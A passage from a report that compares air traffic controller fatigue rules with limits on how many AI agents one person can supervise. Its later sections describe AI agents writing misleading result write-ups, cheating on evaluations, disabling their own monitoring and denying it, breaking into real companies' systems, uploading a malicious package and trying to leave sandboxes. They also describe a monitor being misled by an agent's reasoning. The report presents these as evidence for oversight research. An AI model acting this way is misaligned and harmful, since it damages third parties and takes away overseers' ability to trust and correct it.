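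The suspension expires on 31 December 2026, so the 12-hour requirement should return in 2027 unless the FAA changes the rule again. The agency and the union also agreed to review the 2-2-1 in time for the 2027 schedules.

### Overtime and six-day weeks

The 10-hour rule applies to overtime as well as ordinary shifts, but it doesn't protect days off. In the example above, an overtime shift from 15:00 to 23:00 on Saturday would split the 80-hour weekend into gaps of 32 and 40 hours. The controller would have less time to recover from the midnight shift before the next week.

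Such weeks are common. In the panel's data for early 2024, 18% of working runs lasted six days, and 26% of controllers averaged more than 40 hours a week. Four controllers worked on at least 30 consecutive days in January, and one of them worked on all 70 days of the ten-week period. These runs probably contain fewer shifts than days, because a shift that crosses midnight falls on two dates. One controller who appears to have worked every day in January worked 24 shifts, 20 of them overtime.

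Controllers' overtime rose from 1.7% of working time in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025, when it cost $259 million. In its workforce plan, the FAA calls recent levels far beyond any reasonable use of mandatory overtime and warns of fatigue and burnout. Besides hiring, its main remedy is better scheduling, which would raise time on position from about four hours per shift to more than five. The agency calculates that this increase would be enough to meet its staffing targets.

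This would reduce some sleep loss but require longer periods of sustained attention. Five hours could be split into, for example, three 100-minute sessions, which are within the two-hour limit but run past the point at which Thackray and Touchstone found slower detection. The change may still be worthwhile if controllers get their days off back. An agreement in October 2026 moved in this direction. According to *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* (Ryan, 2026), facilities will track working time and base their scheduling guidelines on expected traffic, and transfers will favour the facilities with the worst shortages.

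### Critical fatigue in Europe

EASA commissioned a study of fatigue at European air traffic services. The study covered 236 controllers, 1,414 duties and 2,416 work sessions, according to EASA's 2024 presentation *Analysis, Prevention and Management of Air Traffic Controller Fatigue*. A related paper, *Assessing Fatigue Risk and Mitigation Strategies for Air Traffic Controllers*, covers 216 volunteers, whose sleep the researchers checked with motion sensors. It found critical levels of fatigue in 5.6% of duties.

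The five main factors were night shifts, difficult weather, monotonous traffic, accumulated lack of sleep and long periods without a break. A service that fixed only its breaks, or only its rest periods, would leave several of these causes in place. More sleep would not make traffic less monotonous, for example, and monotony also appears in the research on light traffic described earlier.

The controllers were volunteers, so people with strong views about fatigue may have been more likely to take part. The 5.6% is an average across services with different rosters, and the figure may be much higher for a controller who works many nights.

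### Naps on the midnight shift

The panel considered sleep a better remedy for lost sleep than coffee or a walk, but the FAA's rules prohibited controllers from sleeping whenever they had assigned duties. The panel thought this might discourage them from sleeping even on a rest break. In July 2024, the FAA and the union agreed to develop a policy that would set a minimum length for these breaks and permit naps, if staffing and workload allowed.

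The FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), in force from 6 August, tells supervisors not to permit sleep in operational areas where controllers separate aircraft. It cites a plan to allow naps elsewhere but sets no minimum break. In 2010, a joint working group recommended a minimum break of two and a half hours on midnight shifts, partly because a supervisor may call a controller back early.

When only two controllers are on duty at night and one takes a long break to sleep, the other works alone, as happened at Zurich before the Überlingen collision. The FAA does not let staff combine positions under one controller for the first 90 minutes of a midnight shift, or until 01:30 if that is later. The panel found no clear rationale for the 90 minutes. After that period, the rule also allows the second controller to rest during the hours when the one still working is likely to be sleepiest.

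### Do controllers want the compressed week?

In the 1999–2000 survey, 86.5% of respondents named fatigue or sleep problems as a disadvantage of their shift system. When asked what they would prefer, they most often chose to work the same shift for weeks or months before rotating. These answers weaken the argument, often made for the 2-2-1, that controllers like it. Controllers may well like having an 80-hour weekend every week but dislike the short turnarounds that produce it. The survey is too old to show what they want now, and the panel recommended a new one.

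Research also offers the schedule some support. A 1973 FAA study found little difference in stress between the 2-2-1 and five midnight shifts in a row, and a later study found better performance on the 2-2-1 than on an alternative rotation. The panel replied that the alternatives in these studies would also cause considerable fatigue. The results are a good reason not to replace the 2-2-1 with just any other schedule, but they don't show that three hours of sleep is enough before a night shift.

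NATCA suggested that facilities consider four ten-hour shifts a week for people who work midnight shifts. This schedule gives them a third day off, but each shift reaches the ten-hour limit on operational duty.

### Which limits rest on data?

The suspended rule requiring 12 hours off before a midnight shift has the best support, since three studies show how little controllers sleep when the gap is shorter. The studies do not show that 12 hours is enough. The FAA and the union gave up the rule because of staffing and did not dispute the sleep evidence. If it returns in 2027, facilities that are still short of controllers will have the same difficulty applying it.

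The evidence supports limiting time at the screen, but the two-hour figure is a convention, and the data would fit 90 minutes at least as well. Local managers and union representatives negotiate the shift patterns at each of the FAA's 313 facilities. In these negotiations, commuting and childcare compete with sleep. Both are legitimate concerns, but the panel found no mechanism to ensure that negotiators also considered the research on fatigue.

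The panel also found no evaluation of whether the rules as a whole reduced fatigue, although the FAA had run a fatigue management programme for 13 years. The equivalent of one and a half full-time employees had primary responsibility for the programme. The FAA kept no central record of planned schedules, so it could not readily compare the rest controllers were supposed to get with the rest they got.

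## What could carry over to people supervising AI agents

The case for using air traffic control as a precedent rests on five premises:

1. The supervisor's attention is the scarce resource.
2. Planners can estimate how much attention the work will take, from task times and from interactions between units.
3. They can set a limit beforehand and hold new work back.
4. Units can wait safely.
5. The organisation can count errors against exposure, meaning the amount of work done, and correct the limit.

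All five are broadly true of en route control. For AI agents, there is good reason to think that people can hold back new work, but very little evidence on how many errors supervisors make.

### Is attention the scarce resource?

Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, describes a bottleneck much like the controller's: programmers can review agents' work only so fast.

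Most people run too few agents to test that limit. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured the most agents each user ran at once on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, during one week in June 2026. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* covers 30 days of use of Claude Code, a similar tool from Anthropic. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents.

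| Users | Most agents at once |
|---|---|
| Codex, personal accounts | 64% never ran two at once |
| Codex, company accounts | 67% never ran two at once |
| Codex, OpenAI's own staff | 11% never ran two at once; 29% ran five or more |
| Claude Code | 84% ran one or two; 4.7% ran four or more |
| Microsoft interviewees | Usually three; personal records mostly from three to eight |

Peak counts also overstate how much people supervise. In Jellyfish Research's data, only 6.1% of active time involved more than one agent. Jellyfish Research calls human attention the binding constraint, but usage records can't show why people stop at two. Money is another possible reason. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and only 9% said that cost and usage limits did not affect how they used agents. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and run far more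 agents, though they also know the tools unusually well.

The evidence of strain is better for people who do use agents heavily. In the survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Yet 83% said agents had reduced their workload. Both can be true, because an agent may save hours of typing and still leave the developer with the most tiring part of the job. The respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample.

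People who supervise agents change their methods, as controllers do in heavy traffic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

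That may be a sensible use of attention, but some of the approvals people still give are careless. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Among other developers, 67% did, which is not a significant difference. Neither source relates these habits to the number of agents, so they don't show whether people check less carefully as they add agents.

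### Estimating the work

A capacity model for agents would add up the time a supervisor spends answering questions, reviewing results and reconciling overlapping changes. This would be difficult because agents vary far more than aircraft. Claude Code's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but in early 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. One agent might need attention dozens of times an hour and another hardly at all, so a count of agents is probably an even worse guide to workload than a count of aircraft.

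The supervisor matters as well. In Wu and colleagues' study of how much autonomy developers gave their agents, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, while differences between kinds of task explained only 2%. Most of the rest was unexplained. A company would therefore do better to time its own supervisors than to use a table of standard times.

Agents can conflict with one another, as aircraft can. Of 16 developers in a later experiment by Long and colleagues, 14 had experienced overlapping or conflicting edits. One interviewee found that sorting out overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. A supervisor can prevent many of these conflicts by dividing the work. Eleven of the 14 interviewees did this so that agents would not touch each other's output, much as standard cruising levels keep opposing traffic apart.

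*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes it as crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors, and notes that the number of people a manager can supervise depends on the goal and the field. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes a formula:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

V is variety, the range of situations that agents can produce or a human can respond to, and G is the gain from aids such as automatic summaries and filtering. A company would block any deployment that failed the test. This is similar to a sector limit, but variety is much harder to measure than minutes of work.

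### An invented agent limit

If each agent needs two four-minute reviews an hour, and the supervisor spends one minute an hour reconciling the work of each pair of agents, supervising N agents takes 8N + N(N − 1)/2 minutes an hour.

| Agents | Reviews | Reconciling | Total minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 48 | 15 | 63 |

With a limit of 42 minutes, or 70% of the hour, a supervisor can handle at most four agents. If the supervisor separates the tasks so well that nothing needs reconciling, five agents take 40 minutes and fit within the limit. If each review takes five minutes instead of four, four agents need 46 minutes, so the maximum falls to three.

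A second supervisor doubles the limit only if the work can be divided into independent parts. Two supervisors have 84 minutes between them. Eight agents split evenly between two separate projects need 76 minutes of supervision, but eight on the same project need 92, because there are 28 pairs of agents to reconcile instead of 12.

EUROCONTROL chose the 70% threshold for controllers and a particular list of tasks, and nobody appears to have tested a threshold for people supervising agents. The right figure could be lower, because switching between unrelated tasks takes effort that the formula leaves out, or higher, because a finished piece of code can usually wait. Raising the threshold from 60% to 90% would increase the limit from three agents to five.

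### Holding new work back

Queuing agents before launch is the counterpart of ground delay, because an agent that has not started needs no supervision. Software can already do this kind of scheduling. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler that makes agents take turns when a model provider limits the number of requests per minute. In simulations with ten or more agents, 72–100% of agents failed without the scheduler and 0–18% failed with it. The provider's limit protects computers, but a scheduler could also hold agents back to limit a human reviewer's workload.

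A supervisor could also use the time a task spends in the queue to settle exactly what it requires, as a clearance delivery controller settles the route while the aircraft is still at the gate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes specifying a task's requirements before accepting it among its recommended controls. The paper analyses 95 failed runs by teams of agents and finds that faults usually entered early, mostly as bad decisions or invented facts about the state of the task.

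Supervisors would have to choose what to cap. Capping the number of agents running at once is like capping a sector's occupancy count, and capping launches per hour is like capping its entry count. For agents that work alone for long periods, it may be better to cap the amount of finished work awaiting review. For example, if no new agent can start while three results are waiting, launches slow automatically when reviews take longer than expected.

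A cap on how many agents one person supervises can be set before the data are perfect. According to *GURU* (2026), US civil rules already stop one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. But a cap is easy to evade if agents can start other agents, and Jellyfish Research could not count agents started that way. It is also easy to override if the person who wants more agents sets it. In air traffic control, flow managers and supervisors share that decision. Someone other than the agent supervisor should therefore approve exceptions, especially at a company like Superset, which wants each person to run 100 agents.

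### Can agents wait safely?

An agent can usually pause until someone answers it, whereas an aircraft in a holding pattern burns fuel. Claude Code often stops by itself. In 35% of the stops Anthropic analysed, it was offering the user a choice of approaches, and in 11% it was asking for approval or confirmation. Several of Long's interviewees had returned to a session to find it waiting for an answer, which wasted time but did no obvious harm. In the invented example, if four agents finish together, the last waits 12 minutes for its review.

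Pausing an agent in the middle of a task is riskier. An agent paused halfway through moving customer records might leave some in the old database and some in the new one. A paused agent's copy of the code can also go out of date while others keep changing it.

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 12 actions per task, so if irreversible actions were spread evenly, about one task in eleven would include at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, and the 0.8% estimate relies on Claude's own classification of single actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off switches and rollbacks may not work for agents whose actions have irreversible consequences.

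A supervisor absorbed in a four-minute review may also miss what another agent does in a 45-second turn. Manheim and Homewood's *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) describes how human control can fail when harm happens faster than a person can understand and react. Agents therefore need to stop automatically before a consequential action and wait for permission. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

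Stopping agents too often would defeat the purpose of using them. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a two-week experiment in which agents got stuck in loops when every intermediate result had to be perfect before the next step. They made progress once they could continue with imperfect code and fix it later. Leaving errors to be fixed later is reasonable when an agent is working on a draft in an isolated copy, but not when it is making a payment.

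A pause also doesn't repair what has already gone wrong. The agents' systems detected a fault in about a third of the 95 failed runs but never removed its effects. Restoring a recent saved state would have helped in few cases. Because the analysis covers only failures, it can't show how often pausing or restoring a saved state succeeds.

### Counting errors and correcting the limit

For agents, the closest counterpart to a loss of separation is a fault that a supervisor approves and someone finds later. To set a limit, a company would need to know how often this happens per review when a supervisor has two, three or five agents.

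Few people collect the necessary records; only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey logged or audited agents' actions. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) follows agents over a series of tasks, as epidemiologists follow patients, and shows that errors can be counted against the number of tasks performed. Answers were wrong or missing in 31% of the first ten tasks and 29% of the later ten. Agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks were somewhat less likely to fail on the next. But these rates measure the agents' errors, not how often supervisors missed them.

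Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. Their account doesn't compare people supervising different numbers of agents.

Long and colleagues measured how many agents people used at once. Their 16 participants each worked on two sets of coding tasks for up to 20 minutes, once with their usual kind of tools and once with a planning tool and dashboard. With the new tools, the average peak rose from 2.31 agents to 3.25, and participants completed 63% more tasks per minute. Their sense of control did not improve significantly. Participants didn't have to review the code, so the experiment can't show whether the quality of review held up.

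The number of agents a person supervises does not by itself show how well they supervise them. *GURU* describes field studies for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots, but their measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

A company could measure review quality directly by planting known errors in agents' work, a method that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends. Suppose supervisors miss 10% of planted errors with two agents and 20% with four. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 400 planted errors, 200 for each number of agents. If 20 supervisors each received one planted error a day, the test would take four working weeks. The company should assign the number of agents at random, because people probably run more agents when the tasks are easy, which would make large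 numbers look safer than they are.

Where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying together the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If supervisors review 80% of changes, detect half the faults in them and fix 90% of those, they remove 36% of all faults. If adding agents cuts coverage to 60% and detection to 40%, the share removed falls to 22%. The company could then lower its cap or show that the extra output is worth the extra faults.

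Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether review time falls while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

### Schwab's shift rules

*Agentic Coding Needs an Air Traffic Control Shift Model* (Schwab, 2026) is the most direct published case for borrowing from air traffic control. Schwab proposes that two people supervise high-risk agent work together for about two hours a day. They would stick to one subject, allow no interruptions, check the design as well as the tests, and stop on time even if the work was going well. Their handover notes would list unresolved risks, assumptions and the conditions for undoing a change. Low-risk work could continue outside these hours, but high-consequence work would wait.

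The proposal draws on aviation's rules and Schwab's own exhaustion after running several agents, not on measurements of supervisors. It is also stricter than the American system for controllers, who average about four hours on position in a shift. Schwab limits hours but not the number of agents, so a pair could follow every rule and still have too many agents to supervise.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses air traffic control in its appendix as a worked example of a general framework for human oversight, with controllers responsible for sectors and managers watching the wider traffic. The example is helpful for dividing up responsibilities, but it doesn't establish how many agents one person can supervise.

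The evidence for adding a second supervisor is as limited for agents as for controllers. Half of the developers in Wu's survey required an extra human review for high-risk changes. Others use AI as the second checker. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) has models from different companies audit each other because the models have different blind spots. To detect when an agent has drifted from the plan, a team in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) uses three planning agents and a fourth that ranks their proposals.

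Using a different model to check an agent's work is probably wise. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, when two agents ran the same model on the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. About 30% of answers were wrong or missing, so independent errors would have produced such a split in about 42% of pairs. These figures imply that when one agent was wrong, the other was also wrong about two-thirds of the time. Some tasks may have been hard for any model, but a copy of the same model is still a weak substitute for an independent check.

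Rotation and enforced breaks are sensible precautions, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend them. The two-hour figure is less certain to apply to people supervising agents, because reading code may tire them faster or slower than watching radar.

### Reports that reveal a misunderstanding

Fixed report formats could save supervisors' attention, as standard phrases do for controllers. The dashboard that Long and colleagues tested showed each agent's status, the files it had touched, a one-line summary and any question waiting for the supervisor. Some teams in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* review plans and diagrams instead of reading every line of code.

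An agent's report of "done" has the same weakness as a pilot's WILCO, because it doesn't show what the agent understood. In Wu's survey, 41% of developers often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 65% had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or took the wrong direction. An agent could restate the task and its limits before starting, as in a readback, and attach test results and a list of changes when it finishes. The supervisor would still need to check some of the work directly, since a correct restatement doesn't guarantee correct work.

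### Which features could carry over?

In the table, "now" means a team could adopt the feature with little effort or expense and without knowing an exact safe limit. "After measurement" means the feature depends on a number nobody has yet measured for agents.

| Air traffic control | Counterpart for agents | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground delay | Queue before launch | Now | Unstarted work needs no supervision |
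| Standard phrases and readbacks | Fixed report formats | Now | Teams can test and change them cheaply |
| Relief briefing | Written handover | Now | The next supervisor needs the open risks and plans |
| Error reports | Planted errors and a log of missed faults | Now | They supply the data for the other limits |
| Sector limit | Cap on running agents | After measurement | A cautious cap can start now, but no data support a particular number |
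| Task-time model | Minutes of review and reconciling | After measurement | Times vary widely between tasks and supervisors |
| Second controller | Second human or AI reviewer | After measurement | The benefit depends on how many errors the two share |
| Time on position | Maximum supervision session | After measurement | No study shows when review quality falls |
| Holding pattern | Pausing an agent in mid-task | Doubtful | It is safe only if the work is isolated or reversible |
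| 70% threshold | The same share of a supervisor's hour | Doubtful | It belongs to a different list of tasks |

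## Where the comparison with AI agents fails

A sector limit works partly because pilots are also looking after the aircraft. An airliner has at least two pilots, so a controller handling 15 airliners is one of at least 31 people looking after them. A person supervising 15 agents may be the only one looking after any of them. Controllers' task times don't include the pilots' work, so applying a sector limit to agents would allow the same number of units without most of the people who help manage them.

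Many AI agents don't need the equivalent of a flight crew. A coding agent working in an isolated copy of a program can fail completely and waste only time and computing power. The lack of a crew matters most for agents that can send messages, spend money, publish software or delete data.

### Work that only an expert can judge

Putting arrivals in a good order takes judgement, but a controller can check safety against a number, such as whether two aircraft are 5 miles apart. Much of what agents produce has no such standard. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, so a supervisor who counted working programs and completed experiments would have recorded two successes. But the papers' authors rejected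 both results. The agents had misjudged what was worth publishing and failed to back out of dead ends.

High scores on standard tests don't remove the need for review either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

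However, some work can be checked exactly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that AI agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow by proving that speeds in these equations can grow without limit in a finite time. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof for Lean, software that checks every logical step, and verify it. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, but that is far quicker than following the whole proof.

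Most work falls between these cases. Tests can show that a program gives the right answers on the examples tested, but not that it was the right program to write. A supervisor can still set a measurable safety standard, for instance by listing the systems an agent may use and counting every attempt to use others.

### Evidence that comes from the agent

Radar is partly independent of the pilot, because the ground station measures the aircraft's position. If a pilot reports turning but the aircraft flies straight on, the controller can see the discrepancy. The supervisor of an AI agent often has only a report written by the agent.

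*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) shows how misleading such a report can be. It describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's gain, and Fable 5's achieved no improvement.

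Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. For example, if identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so checking each sentence would not have been enough to catch the problem.

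The researchers found the problem in the transcripts, which record the agents' reasoning and actions. In one, Fable 5 described the repeats as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher, but it based its method on the original paper without saying so. It had probably seen the paper in training. The test used only one research task, so it can't show how often agents' reports mislead.

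METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a related problem when it tested Sol on software tasks. Its estimate of Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment.

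In principle, agent supervisors could have better evidence than controllers. Software can record every command and file change, and a company can rerun an agent's tests on a clean copy. But a controller takes in a radar screen at a glance, while a long transcript may take hours to read. The record is also reliable only if the agent can't alter it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

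### Agents that pursue the task too far

Pilots want to avoid a collision as much as the controller does. They sometimes take too much risk to save time, as the Army instructor did when he reported traffic in sight before he could see it, but a collision never helps them finish the flight. But an AI agent can sometimes complete its task by doing something its supervisor would have forbidden.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The model's task in each test was to retrieve a piece of secret data from a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

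Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had a similar name to the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
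- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack.

Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements as the explanation for the attacks, but it later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on them alone.

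The incidents are evidence that agents recklessly pursued an assigned task, not that they plotted against their supervisors. Each agent worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt by the agents to hide their actions. Anthropic had also turned off its usual safeguards for the tests, and it considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

Clearer instructions might prevent some of these failures. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 mostly continued as the evidence of a real target grew stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable. So a supervisor can't rely on instructions alone and should also block access to anything the task doesn't require.

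### Copies that fail together

Each airliner a controller handles has its own crew, but the agents one person supervises may all run the same model with the same instructions. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs of one test attacked the same company.

Copies of the same AI model don't always behave alike. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a person supervising ten copies on the same task should expect about two of them to take such actions.

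Shared faults can overwhelm a supervisor even if faults are rare on average. Suppose each of ten agents has a 2% chance of going wrong on any day. If the faults are independent, three or more agents will go wrong on the same day about once in 1,150 days. If every fault has a cause common to all ten agents, they will all go wrong together once in 50 days. Both cases average one faulty agent every five days, so an average error rate would not reveal the difference.

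A shared fault is easier to correct once someone finds it, because the company can stop every copy and change their instructions. Aviation authorities do something similar when they ground an aircraft type. But this helps only if someone notices the first failure before the other copies have done much harm.

### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 agents working at once, and found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. They exchanged 2.7 million messages in that time, more than eight every second. If each message took ten seconds to read, 85 people would have had to read nonstop for all 88 hours to get through them, and the messages were only part of what the agents wrote.

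Nobody could have supervised the agents in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* the way a controller supervises aircraft. The article describes them as autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff gave some groups a version of the problem to prove and others a version to disprove. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, staff moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes. Staff also used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. Their work was closer to flow management than to controlling a sector.

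The run shows that people can direct thousands of agents when the agents are isolated, mistakes mainly waste computing power and software can check the final result. It doesn't show that one person can supervise thousands of agents with access to customers' accounts. OpenAI does not report how many staff were involved, so readers can't calculate the ratio of agents to people.

Speed is a problem even with far fewer agents. Manheim and Homewood argue that people can't meaningfully oversee AI changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's own developers often don't understand what a change will affect. One response is to set limits in advance, as engineers already do for fuel injection, which happens too fast for anyone to supervise. But this requires knowing which actions are safe in every situation the system may meet, which is much harder for a general-purpose agent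 than for fuel injection.

Agents can also start other agents, whereas aircraft can't create more aircraft for a controller to handle. If a supervisor starts four agents, each of which starts three more, and each of those starts another three, the supervisor has 52 agents. A company can control this by giving each original agent a fixed budget and set of permissions, which it must share with any agents it starts. The supervisor then knows the most the whole group can spend or change, even without knowing how many agents it contains.

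### Models that change within months

A controller's experience of a sector stays useful for years because aircraft and procedures change slowly. METR estimates the length of task that AI models can complete with 50% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from 4 minutes in 2023 to 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by May 2026. Review times measured with one year's agents may therefore be useless the next, because each agent will finish larger pieces of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

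A newer model may also be more or less safe than the one before. Anthropic tested several models in simulations based on the cybersecurity incidents, and in other tasks that gave them a reason to leave their sandbox, the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
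| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are probably higher than in a fixed test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, harmful actions became more common, while attempts to leave the sandbox became less common. So a company that had set its limit using Opus 4.7 could not have assumed that the upgrade made a higher limit safe.

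The best reply is that companies can test a model much faster than aviation can test a new aircraft. They can run the same task hundreds of times and keep using the old model until they have the results. But these tests don't measure how many of the agent's mistakes a supervisor misses. The planted-error test described earlier would take 20 supervisors four weeks. If a company changed models every three months, it would spend nearly a third of its time using a limit it had not rechecked. Setting a lower limit during those weeks would reduce the risk. The company would also have to avoid switching models in the middle of a job, as OpenAI did during the Navier–Stokes run.

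### Could AI monitors replace the crew?

An AI monitor checks what an agent does and either blocks an action or alerts a person. Its main advantage is that it can read far more than people can. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a search of 141,006 test runs had found six that affected real organisations. The company later found that the search had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no other incident as serious as the four.

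To do a crew's job, a monitor needs evidence the agent can't distort. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Given the transcript without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

Hiding the reasoning is not a complete solution, though. With the internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the agent had not noticed and described the harm it caused. Two monitors may therefore be better, one that sees the reasoning and one that sees only the actions and their results.

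Like any second checker, the monitor should be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the agent. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor that ran on Opus 4.8, another Claude model, but the test doesn't show whether another company's model would have done better. Agents must also be unable to switch the monitor off or change its instructions.

A monitor that only reviews transcripts afterwards can't prevent harm. Claude Code has an automatic mode that checks each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic calculated that this mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. In a few reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, whereas Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. After three blocks in a row, the system prompts the user to decide what to do.

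Anthropic reports that its newest blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but this doesn't show how well they would catch a new kind of failure. Another set of filters would have stopped all three incidents, but Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much of the intended work.

Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can take up much of a supervisor's day. Suppose a group of agents takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 109 alerts, and 92% of them are false. Checking them all at two minutes each takes more than three and a half hours. A supervisor might start dismissing alerts, just as controllers can become desensitised to conflict alerts.

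A monitor also can't recover from a failure the way a flight crew can. When something fails on an aircraft, the pilots can usually still land it. A monitor can stop an agent, but someone else has to finish the work or repair the damage.

### Which differences raise or lower the limit

The lack of a crew, the need for expert judgement, unreliable reports and agents that overstep their task all give the supervisor more to check, so the limit should be lower. In the earlier invented example, each agent needed two four-minute reviews an hour, and a supervisor could handle four agents. If checking the transcript adds three minutes to every review, the limit falls to two. The limit should also be lower when the model changes often, but only until the company has tested the new model.

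The limit can be higher when agents are isolated and their work can be checked exactly, and because most agents can wait. If software cuts each review from four minutes to one, the same supervisor can handle seven agents. If the agents' work also never overlaps, the limit rises to 21.

A count of agents is the wrong measure because agents can share faults, work fast and start other agents. On its own, the count is also a poor guide to danger, as the cases show. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in isolation, while each of Anthropic's incidents involved agents working alone. A limit of one agent per person would have ruled out the proof without preventing any of the break-ins.

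Along with the cap on unreviewed work suggested earlier, a company could limit what agents can change without permission and how many copies of one model work on the same risky task. It could still cap the number of agents if it set a separate cap for each kind of work.
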